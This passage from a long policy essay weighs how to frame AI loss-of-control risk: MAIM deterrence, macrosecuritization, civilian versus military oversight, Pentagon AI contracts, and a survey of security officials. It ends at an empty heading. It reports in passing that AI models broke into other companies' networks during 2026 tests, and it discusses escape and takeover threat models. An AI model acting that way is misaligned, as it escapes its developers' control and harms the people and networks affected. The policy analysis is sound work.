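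Hendrycks and Khoja think such critics blame MAIM for tensions that any race to superintelligence would cause. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist without their proposal. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage, and a government that considers an attack legitimate may be more willing to order one. The taboo on striking data centers has already weakened. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

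In a review, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage delays American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three steps of the argument hold. The estimates are one person's guesses, but 25% is low for an outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the default.

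Critics have proposed opposing fixes. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when someone makes advanced chips or gathers enough computing power to train a frontier model. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Mazarr would replace the threats with a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would still gather intelligence on the other, keep investing, and make its society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also relies on resilience, including that of the AI industry itself. Mazarr reasons that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so there will be no single moment that calls for an attack. Hiding and dispersing data centers, as Mazarr suggests, would make a preventive strike less tempting, but it would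 also remove the outside check on a reckless developer, a serious loss if progress turned out to be sudden.

### What fear of losing control adds

MAIM can work even if no government fears loss of control, because fear of a rival's success is a sufficient motive. Delaney lists takeover by a misaligned system as one of several reasons China might expect to lose power. This makes the argument easier to present to a defense ministry than a warning about loss of control alone.

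A government that fears only a rival's success will attack a careful project as readily as a reckless one. It may even prefer to attack the careful one, because good safeguards make it more likely that the rival gets a usable weapon. It might also be content to steal the model weights, which would close the gap between the two countries but leave both with a system that might escape.

Fear of losing control would improve these incentives. America's allies have less to fear from an American success than China does, but an escaped system would threaten them too, so they would have reason to object to a recursion. A racing state that doubted its own safeguards would expect to gain less from the race and would be easier to deter. A state that had just crippled its rival's project would also have a reason not to race ahead with its own, whereas if it feared only domination, its sabotage might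 just change who was in the lead.

The fear of domination may also be weaker than MAIM assumes. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence. The reason, as Rendall and colleagues summarize it, is that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, *D* is much smaller than *E*, and the case for stopping a rival depends on *q* after all. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Mazarr sees little sign that either government expects a sudden strategic defeat.

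Advocates could try to alarm both governments, but that has its own danger. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash for RAND, examines what might push a state to attack a rival's AI program. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they find that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A briefing that makes a threat of sabotage credible may therefore also make a real attack more likely.

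American advocates of MAIM would also face difficulty at home. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want the United States to build data centers where China can sabotage them with little loss of life, and to forgo the strongest cybersecurity. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to call such a settlement weak and a surrender to blackmail. The Pentagon would be unlikely to sponsor one, because its job is to protect the country from foreign attack.

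## The case for calling it a danger to humanity rather than to one nation

Supporters of deterrence assume that states will go on treating each other as enemies, and try to make use of their suspicion. Other people who fear loss of control think this suspicion is the main reason states fail to deal with dangers they share. They want to warn governments that an escaped AI system would threaten everyone, and they worry that officials who hear a warning about national security will look for a foreign enemy. Their argument rests largely on one scholar's reading of how states handled earlier dangers, beginning with the atomic bomb.

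### Security above the level of the state

Securitization theory concentrated on states because they easily cast one another as threats and each has an audience ready to listen. A warning on behalf of the whole world has no obvious audience. But Buzan and Wæver (2009) argued in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* that the theory had neglected what happens above the state, and they proposed macrosecuritization to cover it. In a macrosecuritization, the thing under threat is humanity or another group larger than a nation, and one overarching danger gives many smaller security disputes a common frame.

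*Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori, 2024) examines, from China's side, four examples that scholars have proposed: the Cold War, the movement against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. In the Cold War and the war on terror, the enemy was other people. The Cold War organized dozens of local rivalries around a larger one instead of producing cooperation. A warning about AI could have the same effect if "the free world" became the thing under threat. The shared message that advocates have in mind has to present humanity as the potential victim and AI itself as the danger.

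Who delivers the message matters too. Vuori notes that both campaigners and states can make claims on humanity's behalf, but that a state doing so is seeking the position of a major power. China's president, Xi Jinping, promotes a "community of a shared future for humankind", and an American official has some reason to read that as a claim to leadership. Scientists attract less of this suspicion, but they can't compel anyone to act.

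Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the American technical and scientific texts they studied framed AI as a danger to humanity rather than to one nation. Their examples include a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, co-wrote the main case for deterrence, so the two messages do not always come from different people.

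### Why Sears thought states fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral thesis on why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. He finished it shortly before he died in March 2023. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the thesis's abstract, which gives his explanation.

No world government exists to declare an emergency for humanity, so the decision falls to the great powers. (In another paper, Sears counted as great powers only the states able to destroy humanity, which he identified as China, Russia and the United States.) Their leaders hear two competing stories, one in which humanity is in danger and states must restrain themselves together, and another in which the nation is in danger and must keep ahead of its enemies. Sears thought that which story wins depends on how stable the balance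 of power is, how much influence the people telling each story have at home, and what political leaders believe about the threat. When the national story wins, leaders fear the rival more than the common danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014. He also looked more briefly at others, for ten in all. The great powers reached some agreement on four:

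- the spread of nuclear weapons
- biological weapons
- the hole in the ozone layer
- nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause

They did not on the other six, which were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the "climate emergency" and biodiversity loss.

By his definition, macrosecuritization can fail even if states reach an agreement. It fails if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a danger to humanity and offers a way out, but states do not do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. Some of the successes look doubtful by that standard. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. The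 danger grew even though the great powers had agreed. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter and find no successful attempt to macrosecuritize either nuclear weapons or climate change.

### How much ten cases can prove

Ten cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the ten cover only six separate dangers. The same few governments made the decisions in nearly all of the cases. The failures include AI, although its outcome is still open, so a prediction about AI based on Sears's pattern should exclude that case.

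Sears looked only for dangers that somebody had presented as a threat to all humanity, which leaves out any that states contained for their own reasons. Belfield suggests that one omission may be the limits Washington and Moscow placed on missile defenses, which each government accepted largely for its own safety. If a few more such agreements belong in the sample, national security thinking has a better record than Sears gives it.

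A harder problem is that rivalry between states may cause both the national framing and the failure to disarm. Leaders who fear a rival talk about national survival and also refuse to disarm. The two would then appear together in the historical record even if the framing had no effect, and changing it would not make disarmament more likely. Sears's own list of causes includes the balance of power, which advocates can't change by reframing the threat.

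The Cold War provides a rough test, because efforts to limit weapons had different outcomes under the same rivalry. The superpowers concluded a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, so rivals can reach agreement. But those successes may simply reflect how little the superpowers had to give up, rather than how the danger was framed. The 1968 treaty let both keep their own bombs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons on national security grounds and only later negotiated the convention. The United States ended its program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. States seem to restrain themselves most readily over things they can do without, which makes restraint on AI harder, since both Washington and Beijing want AI very much.

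Another explanation of the atomic case is timing. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a paper that builds on Sears, begins with the disagreement in the 1940s over whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. President Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw the danger, armies and alliances had formed around the weapon, and it had become very hard to give up. Deterrence also made a major war less likely in any given year but far worse if it came, so each generation had reason to leave the problem to the next.

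The paper suggests that AI may follow the same course. Each more powerful system would bring large profits and a small risk, so building one more would always be tempting. If that is right, a warning has to come before companies and armies depend on the technology. A message that takes 20 years to build a worldwide consensus may come too late, even if it describes the danger accurately, and an early warning to one government could be worth more.

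Part of Sears's thesis holds up and is useful, though it falls short of a law of history. He showed that the two stories usually compete for the same officials' attention and that officials have often sided with the nation, but not that a different story would have changed their decisions.

### "Against Aschenbrenner" and its critics

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 essay that takes its theory from Sears, accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he predicts. It reports that *Situational Awareness* uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Word counts are a crude measure, but Aschenbrenner also treats a country as the enemy when he writes that what most keeps him up at night is the thought of China or another adversary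 stealing the key model weights.

The essay's best objection to Aschenbrenner's plan is that a security establishment probably can't change its priorities once the United States is ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a secure lead so that the government can use some of it to work on safety. Somebody would have to persuade officials that national survival depends on being first, and then, once the country had its lead, persuade the same officials that being first no longer matters so much.

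One commenter replied that Aschenbrenner expects the turn to be short. He thinks researchers could solve the safety problem within months if they had a lead of a year or two, and speaks of taking perhaps six extra months. If six months of caution would be enough, racing and then pausing briefly is at least a coherent plan. If the problem needs many years, no lead that Aschenbrenner describes would be long enough, and the United States would need an agreement with its rivals anyway.

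The essay's author believes such an agreement is easier to reach for AI than it was for the bomb. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, it already had bombs that the Soviet Union lacked, whereas nobody has superintelligence to give up. Building superintelligence may also cost so much that only a few governments and companies could try, and they might not pay for it unless they were first convinced that their survival was at stake. On this view, national security framing could help fund what its supporters fear. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because private investors have since paid for enormous data centers without any declaration of emergency.

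Another commenter raised the objection that advocates of the shared message find hardest to answer. He saw too much political opposition to any sensible policy, and noted that JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. Security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to change that. Buzan and Wæver's point about the difficulty of finding an audience supports him. A message to the Pentagon would reach a few people who might be able to halt a training run, which none of the billions reached by a message to humanity can do.

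The author answered that national security framing was among the worst of the remaining options, since it could also undo existing ordinary governance of AI, and that Republicans also care about things other than national security. The commenter then asked what the alternative was, if neither a shared message nor a pause was likely. The question was fair, because the author's reply identifies no audience with the power to act. But the commenter, who said he was proposing only outreach to security officials and not a Manhattan Project for AI, conceded that he expected the outreach to lead more or less inevitably to such a project.

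Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer a way between these positions. They think a national response can be a first step toward a shared one, because a government can mobilize its own agencies more easily than it can negotiate with other governments. In their view, the most important factor is what officials believe the threat is. "An AI system could escape and attack American hospitals" is a national message, but it involves no foreign enemy, and a Chinese official could say the same about Chinese hospitals. A Chinese official could not adopt the message "China may get there first", because it treats China as the threat. An advocate can therefore talk to generals about the danger to the nation and still follow most of Sears's advice, as long as the advocate keeps presenting the AI itself as the source of that danger.

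Speaking for humanity also has dangers. A worldwide emergency could justify very large emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention, as an extreme possibility, mass surveillance to stop anyone from developing destructive technologies. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, found that Sears largely approved of using security to raise the importance of such risks. He had some doubts, though, and in a September 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

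### What the shared appeals have produced

Since 2025, the shared message has gained much better-known supporters. In September of that year, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what no AI developer may do. Their suggestions included two specific bans that directly concern loss of control, one on systems that can copy themselves without permission and one on systems that people cannot shut down immediately.

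The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked the Trump administration for off-switches on national security grounds, organized the statement. More than 100,000 people signed, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. A message about humanity can evidently win over security officials, but both had left office, and the statement doesn't give any government a specific task.

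On November 23, 2026, five weeks before the red-lines deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to start work. He called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can speak for the world but has almost no authority to act on its behalf. His term ends on December 31, so a successor will have to pursue the request.

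Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a more practical proposal on November 30. He wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it may soon be able to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China, Russia and the United States, the three powers whose consent Sears considered essential. But it works by consensus and cannot bind its members.

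The proposal also has a drawback at home. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Even a government that sincerely seeks a worldwide agreement can leave its own companies unregulated while it waits for one.

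By early December 2026, none of these appeals had produced a binding agreement between the great powers. The two from November are too recent to judge, but the two from 2025 are more than a year old and have so far mostly shown that the message can attract signatures.

### Whether "AI security" means the same thing abroad

Governments that agree on a shared danger also have to mean the same thing by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on official texts about AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. For each government, they built a network linking terms that appeared within 15 words of each other. They measured how many other terms each term was linked to, and which terms were most closely associated with "safety". An association score of 0 means that two terms appear together no more often than chance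 would predict, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term (share of other terms it links to) | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *ānquán*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Terms closest to "safety" (closeness score) | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

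Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things. European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system whose performance they can improve, and Chinese officials as part of the social order. Guo and Zhang think these differences explain coordination failures better than a clash of values does.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the Chinese texts, the link between safety and stability is only slightly stronger than the link between safety and testing, which would be familiar to American engineers. The American texts include President Biden's revoked 2023 order, so the American network partly reflects abandoned policy. The Chinese results also combine safety with security, which the English texts can distinguish.

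None of the five terms closest to "safety" in each of Guo and Zhang's networks refers to human control or to an AI system escaping it. Guo and Zhang do not stress this finding, but it matters more for loss of control than those they do. The official texts deal mostly with products, services and content. All three governments may quickly agree to a proposal on "AI safety" without committing to anything about loss of control. Negotiators would do better to name an act that engineers in Beijing and California could both recognize, such as running a system that can copy itself to outside servers.

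## The case for keeping AI risk in civilian hands

Warning all humanity about AI still means asking governments to treat it as an emergency, which defenders of civilian control want to avoid. Some object mainly to what security agencies would do to AI development. Others distrust the loss-of-control warning itself and think it helps AI companies sell unreliable products to the military.

### A self-fulfilling forecast

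Anton Leicht (2025), who writes on AI policy, made the first objection in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, a week after Hendrycks and colleagues published their case for deterrence. He noticed that they and Aschenbrenner both assumed security agencies would soon take a leading part in developing AI. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean this transfer of control, whereas securitization theory uses the word for an act of persuasion. He places cases of securitisation on a scale, with the Manhattan Project at one end and energy production in the middle. Computers and the internet are at the other end because they have great strategic value but stayed mostly in private hands.

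Leicht saw no reason why AI had to become a government project like the Manhattan Project. The atomic bomb might never have been built without government money, whereas AI companies have customers and investors. A government takeover would be expensive, and it would anger the technology investors in President Trump's coalition, who wanted the government to leave their industry alone. It might also set the United States back in a race it seemed to be winning. Leicht thought the military had less to gain from AI than the economy did, since a system reliable enough for an office may still be far too unreliable for a battlefield. He conceded that an external shock could outweigh these arguments.

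He suspected that people spoke as if the matter were settled partly because doing so benefited them. AI developers with close government ties are harder for newcomers to displace. Defense contractors profit more directly, because a base of Pentagon contracts can sustain a company for years. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how technology firms have since remade defense contracting and gained access to Pentagon money. Safety advocates hope that Republicans who oppose regulation will listen to them, as the Future of Life Institute did when it asked for off-switches.

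The forecast then influences people who gain nothing from it. A think tank that expects the Pentagon to take charge rewrites its proposals in security terms to avoid being left out. Funders pay for more such work, officials keep hearing the same arguments, and fewer people ask whether the Pentagon should take charge. The forecast may still be true, even if a contractor profits from it.

Leicht gives five reasons to resist the change:

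- The public loses oversight. Officials can dismiss outside experts for not knowing the secret facts, and can weigh risks against benefits without answering for the result.
- The change is hard to reverse, because secrets, contracts and budget lines all acquire defenders.
- Conflict between countries becomes more likely. Countries that lose access to the best AI may fight before a rival's lead becomes decisive. Leicht notes that Eric Schmidt warned of such instability in a book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, before co-writing the case for deterrence.
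- The commercial sector suffers as competition, revenue and private investment dry up.
- Safety gets worse, because a military race gives developers stronger reasons to cut corners than a commercial one does.

The last two drawbacks are hard to reconcile. If security control deprives AI companies of money and competition, it may slow them down, which many people who fear loss of control would count as a benefit. A clumsy government program could be both slower and more reckless, but Leicht doesn't argue this. Irreversibility matters most to advocates, because without it they could try the security agencies and turn elsewhere if that failed. But security control isn't always irreversible. The internet, one of Leicht's examples of a civilian technology, grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for.

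### What happened after March 2025

When Leicht wrote, there was considerable evidence that the US government was leaving AI alone. The Pentagon's AI contracts were small, and nothing suggested that it was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. China's government also kept more distance from its AI companies than from its arms makers.

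In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on the military's classified networks. OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to work alongside combat commands. Defense One (2026) reports that military planners used Anthropic's tools to prepare the January 3 raid into Venezuela, and that the company learned of it only afterward.

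The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over who sets the limits on how the company's models are used. Anthropic refused to put its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday in February 2026. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a few hours later OpenAI announced its own deal, as Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* recounts. Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned that decision in August.

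Leicht underestimated how much the military would want these systems. He also expected civilian politics to restrain the security agencies under this administration, but in the Anthropic dispute the president pushed harder than his defense secretary. Leicht was more accurate about ownership. Private companies still build frontier AI, and the four contracts total less than 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's yearly budget of almost a trillion dollars. On his own scale, the security establishment has gained a large say in how people use AI and a much smaller one in how companies develop it.

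*The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (New Savanna, 2026) quotes Casey Mock, who blamed the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic on the story the AI safety community had told for years, and compared that story's audience to a six-year-old raised on McDonald's commercials. The contracts give little support to this version of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Their stated aim is to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which an army would want from any useful software. The quarrel with Anthropic was about spying and weapons, not superintelligence. The usefulness of AI explains the Pentagon's interest at least as well as the safety community's story does.

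### Safety engineering and its rivals

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a different self-fulfilling prophecy. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power. In their account, technologists claim that the United States is in an arms race and that AI may threaten human existence, then use both claims to argue for looser standards so that the military can adopt AI quickly. The military then adopts unreliable systems, which damage the national security they were supposed to serve.

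The standards they defend date from the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, helped found the numerical analysis of risk. He separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a machine is to kill people from society's job of deciding, through its institutions, how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. A limit like this, above which somebody has to act, is called a risk threshold.

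Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, as an example. Under it, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the risk where they can't, and the standard defines how much risk is acceptable. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe and how probable the harm is. The worse the grade, the more senior the official who must accept the risk before troops use the equipment, and an AI developer cannot accept it instead.

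They use another scale, Safety Integrity Levels, to illustrate a numerical threshold. It rates a protective system by how often it fails when needed. At the lowest level, the system may fail between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10. At the highest, it may fail no more than 1 time in 10,000. Khlaaf has separately said that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate, which would fall far short of even the lowest level. The comparison is loose, because accuracy varies a great deal with the task and an analyst may catch a wrong answer, but it does explain why she wants a number for each military use.

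On this account, AI companies use safety engineers' terms without the numerical standards that go with them. A traditional safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI developers have applied the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures, without saying what counts as undermining or how small the chance must be. Ortega's "national security case" would face part of the same objection, because it covers a general-purpose model rather than one use of it. Aviation regulators approve a particular design for particular conditions, and Khlaaf and Myers West think judging a model fit for war by its score on general puzzles makes no more sense than certifying a generic vehicle.

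Advocates of civilian control have some evidence that military practice has loosened. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was assigned to work out how to evaluate AI models, favored general tests of ability over traditional safety methods. A unit for rapid experiments then replaced it. Defense One later reported that an AI company official worried most that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

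Neither example shows that fear of extinction played a part. Khlaaf and Myers West treat the arms race and existential risk as a single pretext, but an official who wants to beat China has a reason to waive tests, while one who thinks AI may escape has a reason to demand more of them. Vice President Vance, whom they quote, was arguing for faster building when he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

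### Harm without an escape

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, argues that talk of rogue AI distracts people from how the military already uses AI. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it. Officials called off the operation after finding that the model had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. One source said the false report "almost started a war".

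In this incident, a person relied on a wrong answer. No system escaped and nobody intended harm, so guarding model weights or adding an off-switch would not have prevented it, but the testing that Khlaaf and Myers West want might have helped. The main appeals to defense officials have a gap because they focus mostly on how the military can protect the country from AI, and less on how to protect the country from the military's own use of AI.

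It is less clear that doomsday talk caused the gap. Biddle contrasts the silence over the ship with the uproar earlier that month when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger to humanity. Lennard (2026) adds a motive in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that warnings of extinction are convenient for executives who face growing opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms. But attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another, and The Straits Times reported the resignation and the ship in the same article. Biddle also complains that accounts of how a language model could end humanity are vague, but his own account of how boarding one ship could lead to human extinction skips several steps too.

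### Allies who disagree about the danger

Leicht could work with people who fear loss of control. He lists unsafe racing among the drawbacks of security control, and he wants a coalition against security control that includes the AI safety movement, some leading AI companies, free-market conservatives and opponents of foreign conflict. But Khlaaf and Myers West think those companies and much of the safety movement caused the problem. They call existential risk speculative, and by "loss of human control" they mean losing control over targeting and the use of force.

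They also disagree with Leicht, who wants to keep the military at a distance. They admire the military's older safety rules and want officers to defend those rules against Silicon Valley. They even argue in national security terms, warning that careless adoption of AI may put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Khlaaf took this as a reason to doubt that such companies should help build the military's safeguards. It is also direct evidence that AI systems can act outside their developers' control, so calling this risk "speculative" is harder to defend now than it was in April 2025. The definition of safety that Khlaaf and Myers West use includes such behavior, because it covers any hazardous effect a system has on its surroundings. Their remaining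 objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a disastrous escape. They are right, and this is a serious difficulty for a method that depends on numerical estimates, but it is no reason to think the chance is small.

### If the agencies are coming anyway

Supporters of national security framing can reply that if security agencies will take over regardless, as Aschenbrenner expects, advocates who stay away only leave the decisions to people who care less about safety. This reply has grown stronger since 2025, because the Pentagon did get involved and military writers are thinking about superintelligence for themselves. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, expects AI that exceeds human ability within about a decade and argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain it.

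The reply also depends on how much harm advocates can prevent from inside. Suppose Leicht is right that security control is harmful on balance. Let *r* be the chance of security control if advocates stay away, *s* the amount their lobbying adds to that chance, and *f* the fraction of the harm they prevent by joining. The expected harm is proportional to *r* if they stay away and to (*r* + *s*) × (1 − *f*) if they join, so joining is better only if *f* is greater than *s* / (*r* + *s*). If security control is 80% likely without them and their lobbying adds five percentage points, they have to prevent more than about 6% of the harm. If it is 20% likely and their lobbying adds another 20 points, they have to prevent more than half.

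Militaries already use AI, so *r* is effectively 1 for military use, and even slight influence would justify taking part. Nobody knows *r* for government control over how companies develop AI, and Leicht's warning still applies to anyone who talks as if such control were certain.

Anthropic's experience suggests that *f* may be low. The company had worked with the Pentagon since July 2025 under a contract that included forecasting AI risks. When it insisted on two limits, the government expelled it and had a replacement the same day. Anthropic's one clear victory came from a court. OpenAI says that its own agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, so a company that works with the Pentagon may still win terms. Outsiders can't easily check those terms, because the government blacked out the entire section on oversight in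 the contract document it released. Khlaaf objects that any company forecasting the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest. An independent adviser with no product to sell would avoid that conflict but lose most of the leverage.

### What civilian control would involve

Leicht describes the alternative only in outline. Companies would keep leading AI development, and the military would buy some of the results. Legislatures would deal with the risks through civilian technology policy, and the debate would stay public. Khlaaf and Myers West ask for more. They want bodies drawn from civil society, legislatures and the courts to decide how much risk and how many deaths are acceptable, and tests designed for each use. Khlaaf also wants independent assessors to judge the risks, so that the judgment doesn't rest on the companies' own claims.

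These plans would do little about loss of control as they stand. Testing for a particular use starts when somebody proposes that use, but developers were still testing the models that broke into other networks in 2026. A civilian regulator would need the authority to license companies' largest projects, inspect them, require prompt incident reports and order a halt. The licensing agency that Harris, Harris and Beall proposed to the State Department in 2024 comes close to this. Such a regulator could still ask security agencies for what only they have, such as intelligence on foreign laboratories, while making the decisions itself.

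Civilian control is also slow, and Khlaaf and Myers West admit that a society can take years or decades to agree on acceptable risks. The Intercept had to sue to obtain some 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts, many heavily redacted, and classification would make such scrutiny harder. Members of Congress responded to the alarm of 2026 with proposals ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to a halt in AI development, but Trump and some of his main allies oppose drastic curbs.

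Leicht's coalition could succeed in keeping the military out of AI oversight and still leave AI with no effective overseer. Free-market conservatives would join it to keep the government away from AI companies altogether, while safety advocates would join to get better rules. The two groups agree on little besides keeping the military out.

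## What officials and the public say when the danger is described in different ways

The cases for and against national security framing both depend on guesses about how people react to warnings about AI. Supporters expect defense officials to take loss of control seriously once it is explained in defense terms, while critics expect them to conclude that the country must build AI faster. Pollsters and campaigners have gathered a lot of evidence on these reactions since 2025, but most of it comes from the American public and very little from officials.

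### What security professionals believe

The best evidence on the intended audience is a survey of 111 American national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Of these professionals, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They include retired generals and former officials at under secretary level.

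The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Answers clustered toward the high and low ends, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, so few people hold the median view. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) misreports the 33% median as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape control.

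Officials who find loss of control plausible may still rank other AI threats higher. When the institute asked for the three biggest AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI, a slow form of loss of control, tied for third at 39%. The officials in Wasil and colleagues' scenario have similar priorities.

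Most respondents do not expect loss of control to end the world, either. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. An advocate who opens with extinction would be asking most of them to accept a claim they consider very unlikely, when they already accept a milder one.

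Respondents estimated the risk of a catastrophe on that scale and said how much of this risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of those who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable, a result the institute put at the top of its press release. But only 56 people gave such answers, so the 61% is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. About nine of them put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it. The question also covered any catastrophe that AI causes, including one that terrorists bring about with its help, so it does not measure fear of losing control.

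The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. This convenience sample, drawn from people the researchers could easily reach, probably contains too many who already care about AI risk. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample is unlikely to include officers who have never thought about the subject, whom advocates most need to persuade. The Future of Life Institute, which advocates on loss of control, supported the survey. The timing may have lowered the concern that respondents reported, because the survey closed on July 15, 2026, just before companies disclosed that AI models had broken out of tests.

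The survey cannot show why these professionals believe what they do. They may have listened to advocates, read the news, or used AI tools that misbehaved. Some may have moved into AI policy, and so into the institute's networks, because they were already worried. Even if all of them had attended a briefing on loss of control as a national security threat, researchers could not measure its effect without a similar group that had not attended.

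Believing in the danger also did not lead officials to agree on what to do. Asked to weigh developing AI quickly against developing it safely, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. Only 13% of respondents put the chance of loss of control below 10%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the sample favored speed while putting that chance at 10% or higher, a combination of views that worries critics of national security framing.

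There may be a narrow opening for the message that all humanity shares the danger. Sixty-one percent of respondents said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. But only 44% had confidence in international coordination as a way to reduce catastrophic AI risks, the lowest figure for any safeguard listed.

### What an experiment adds

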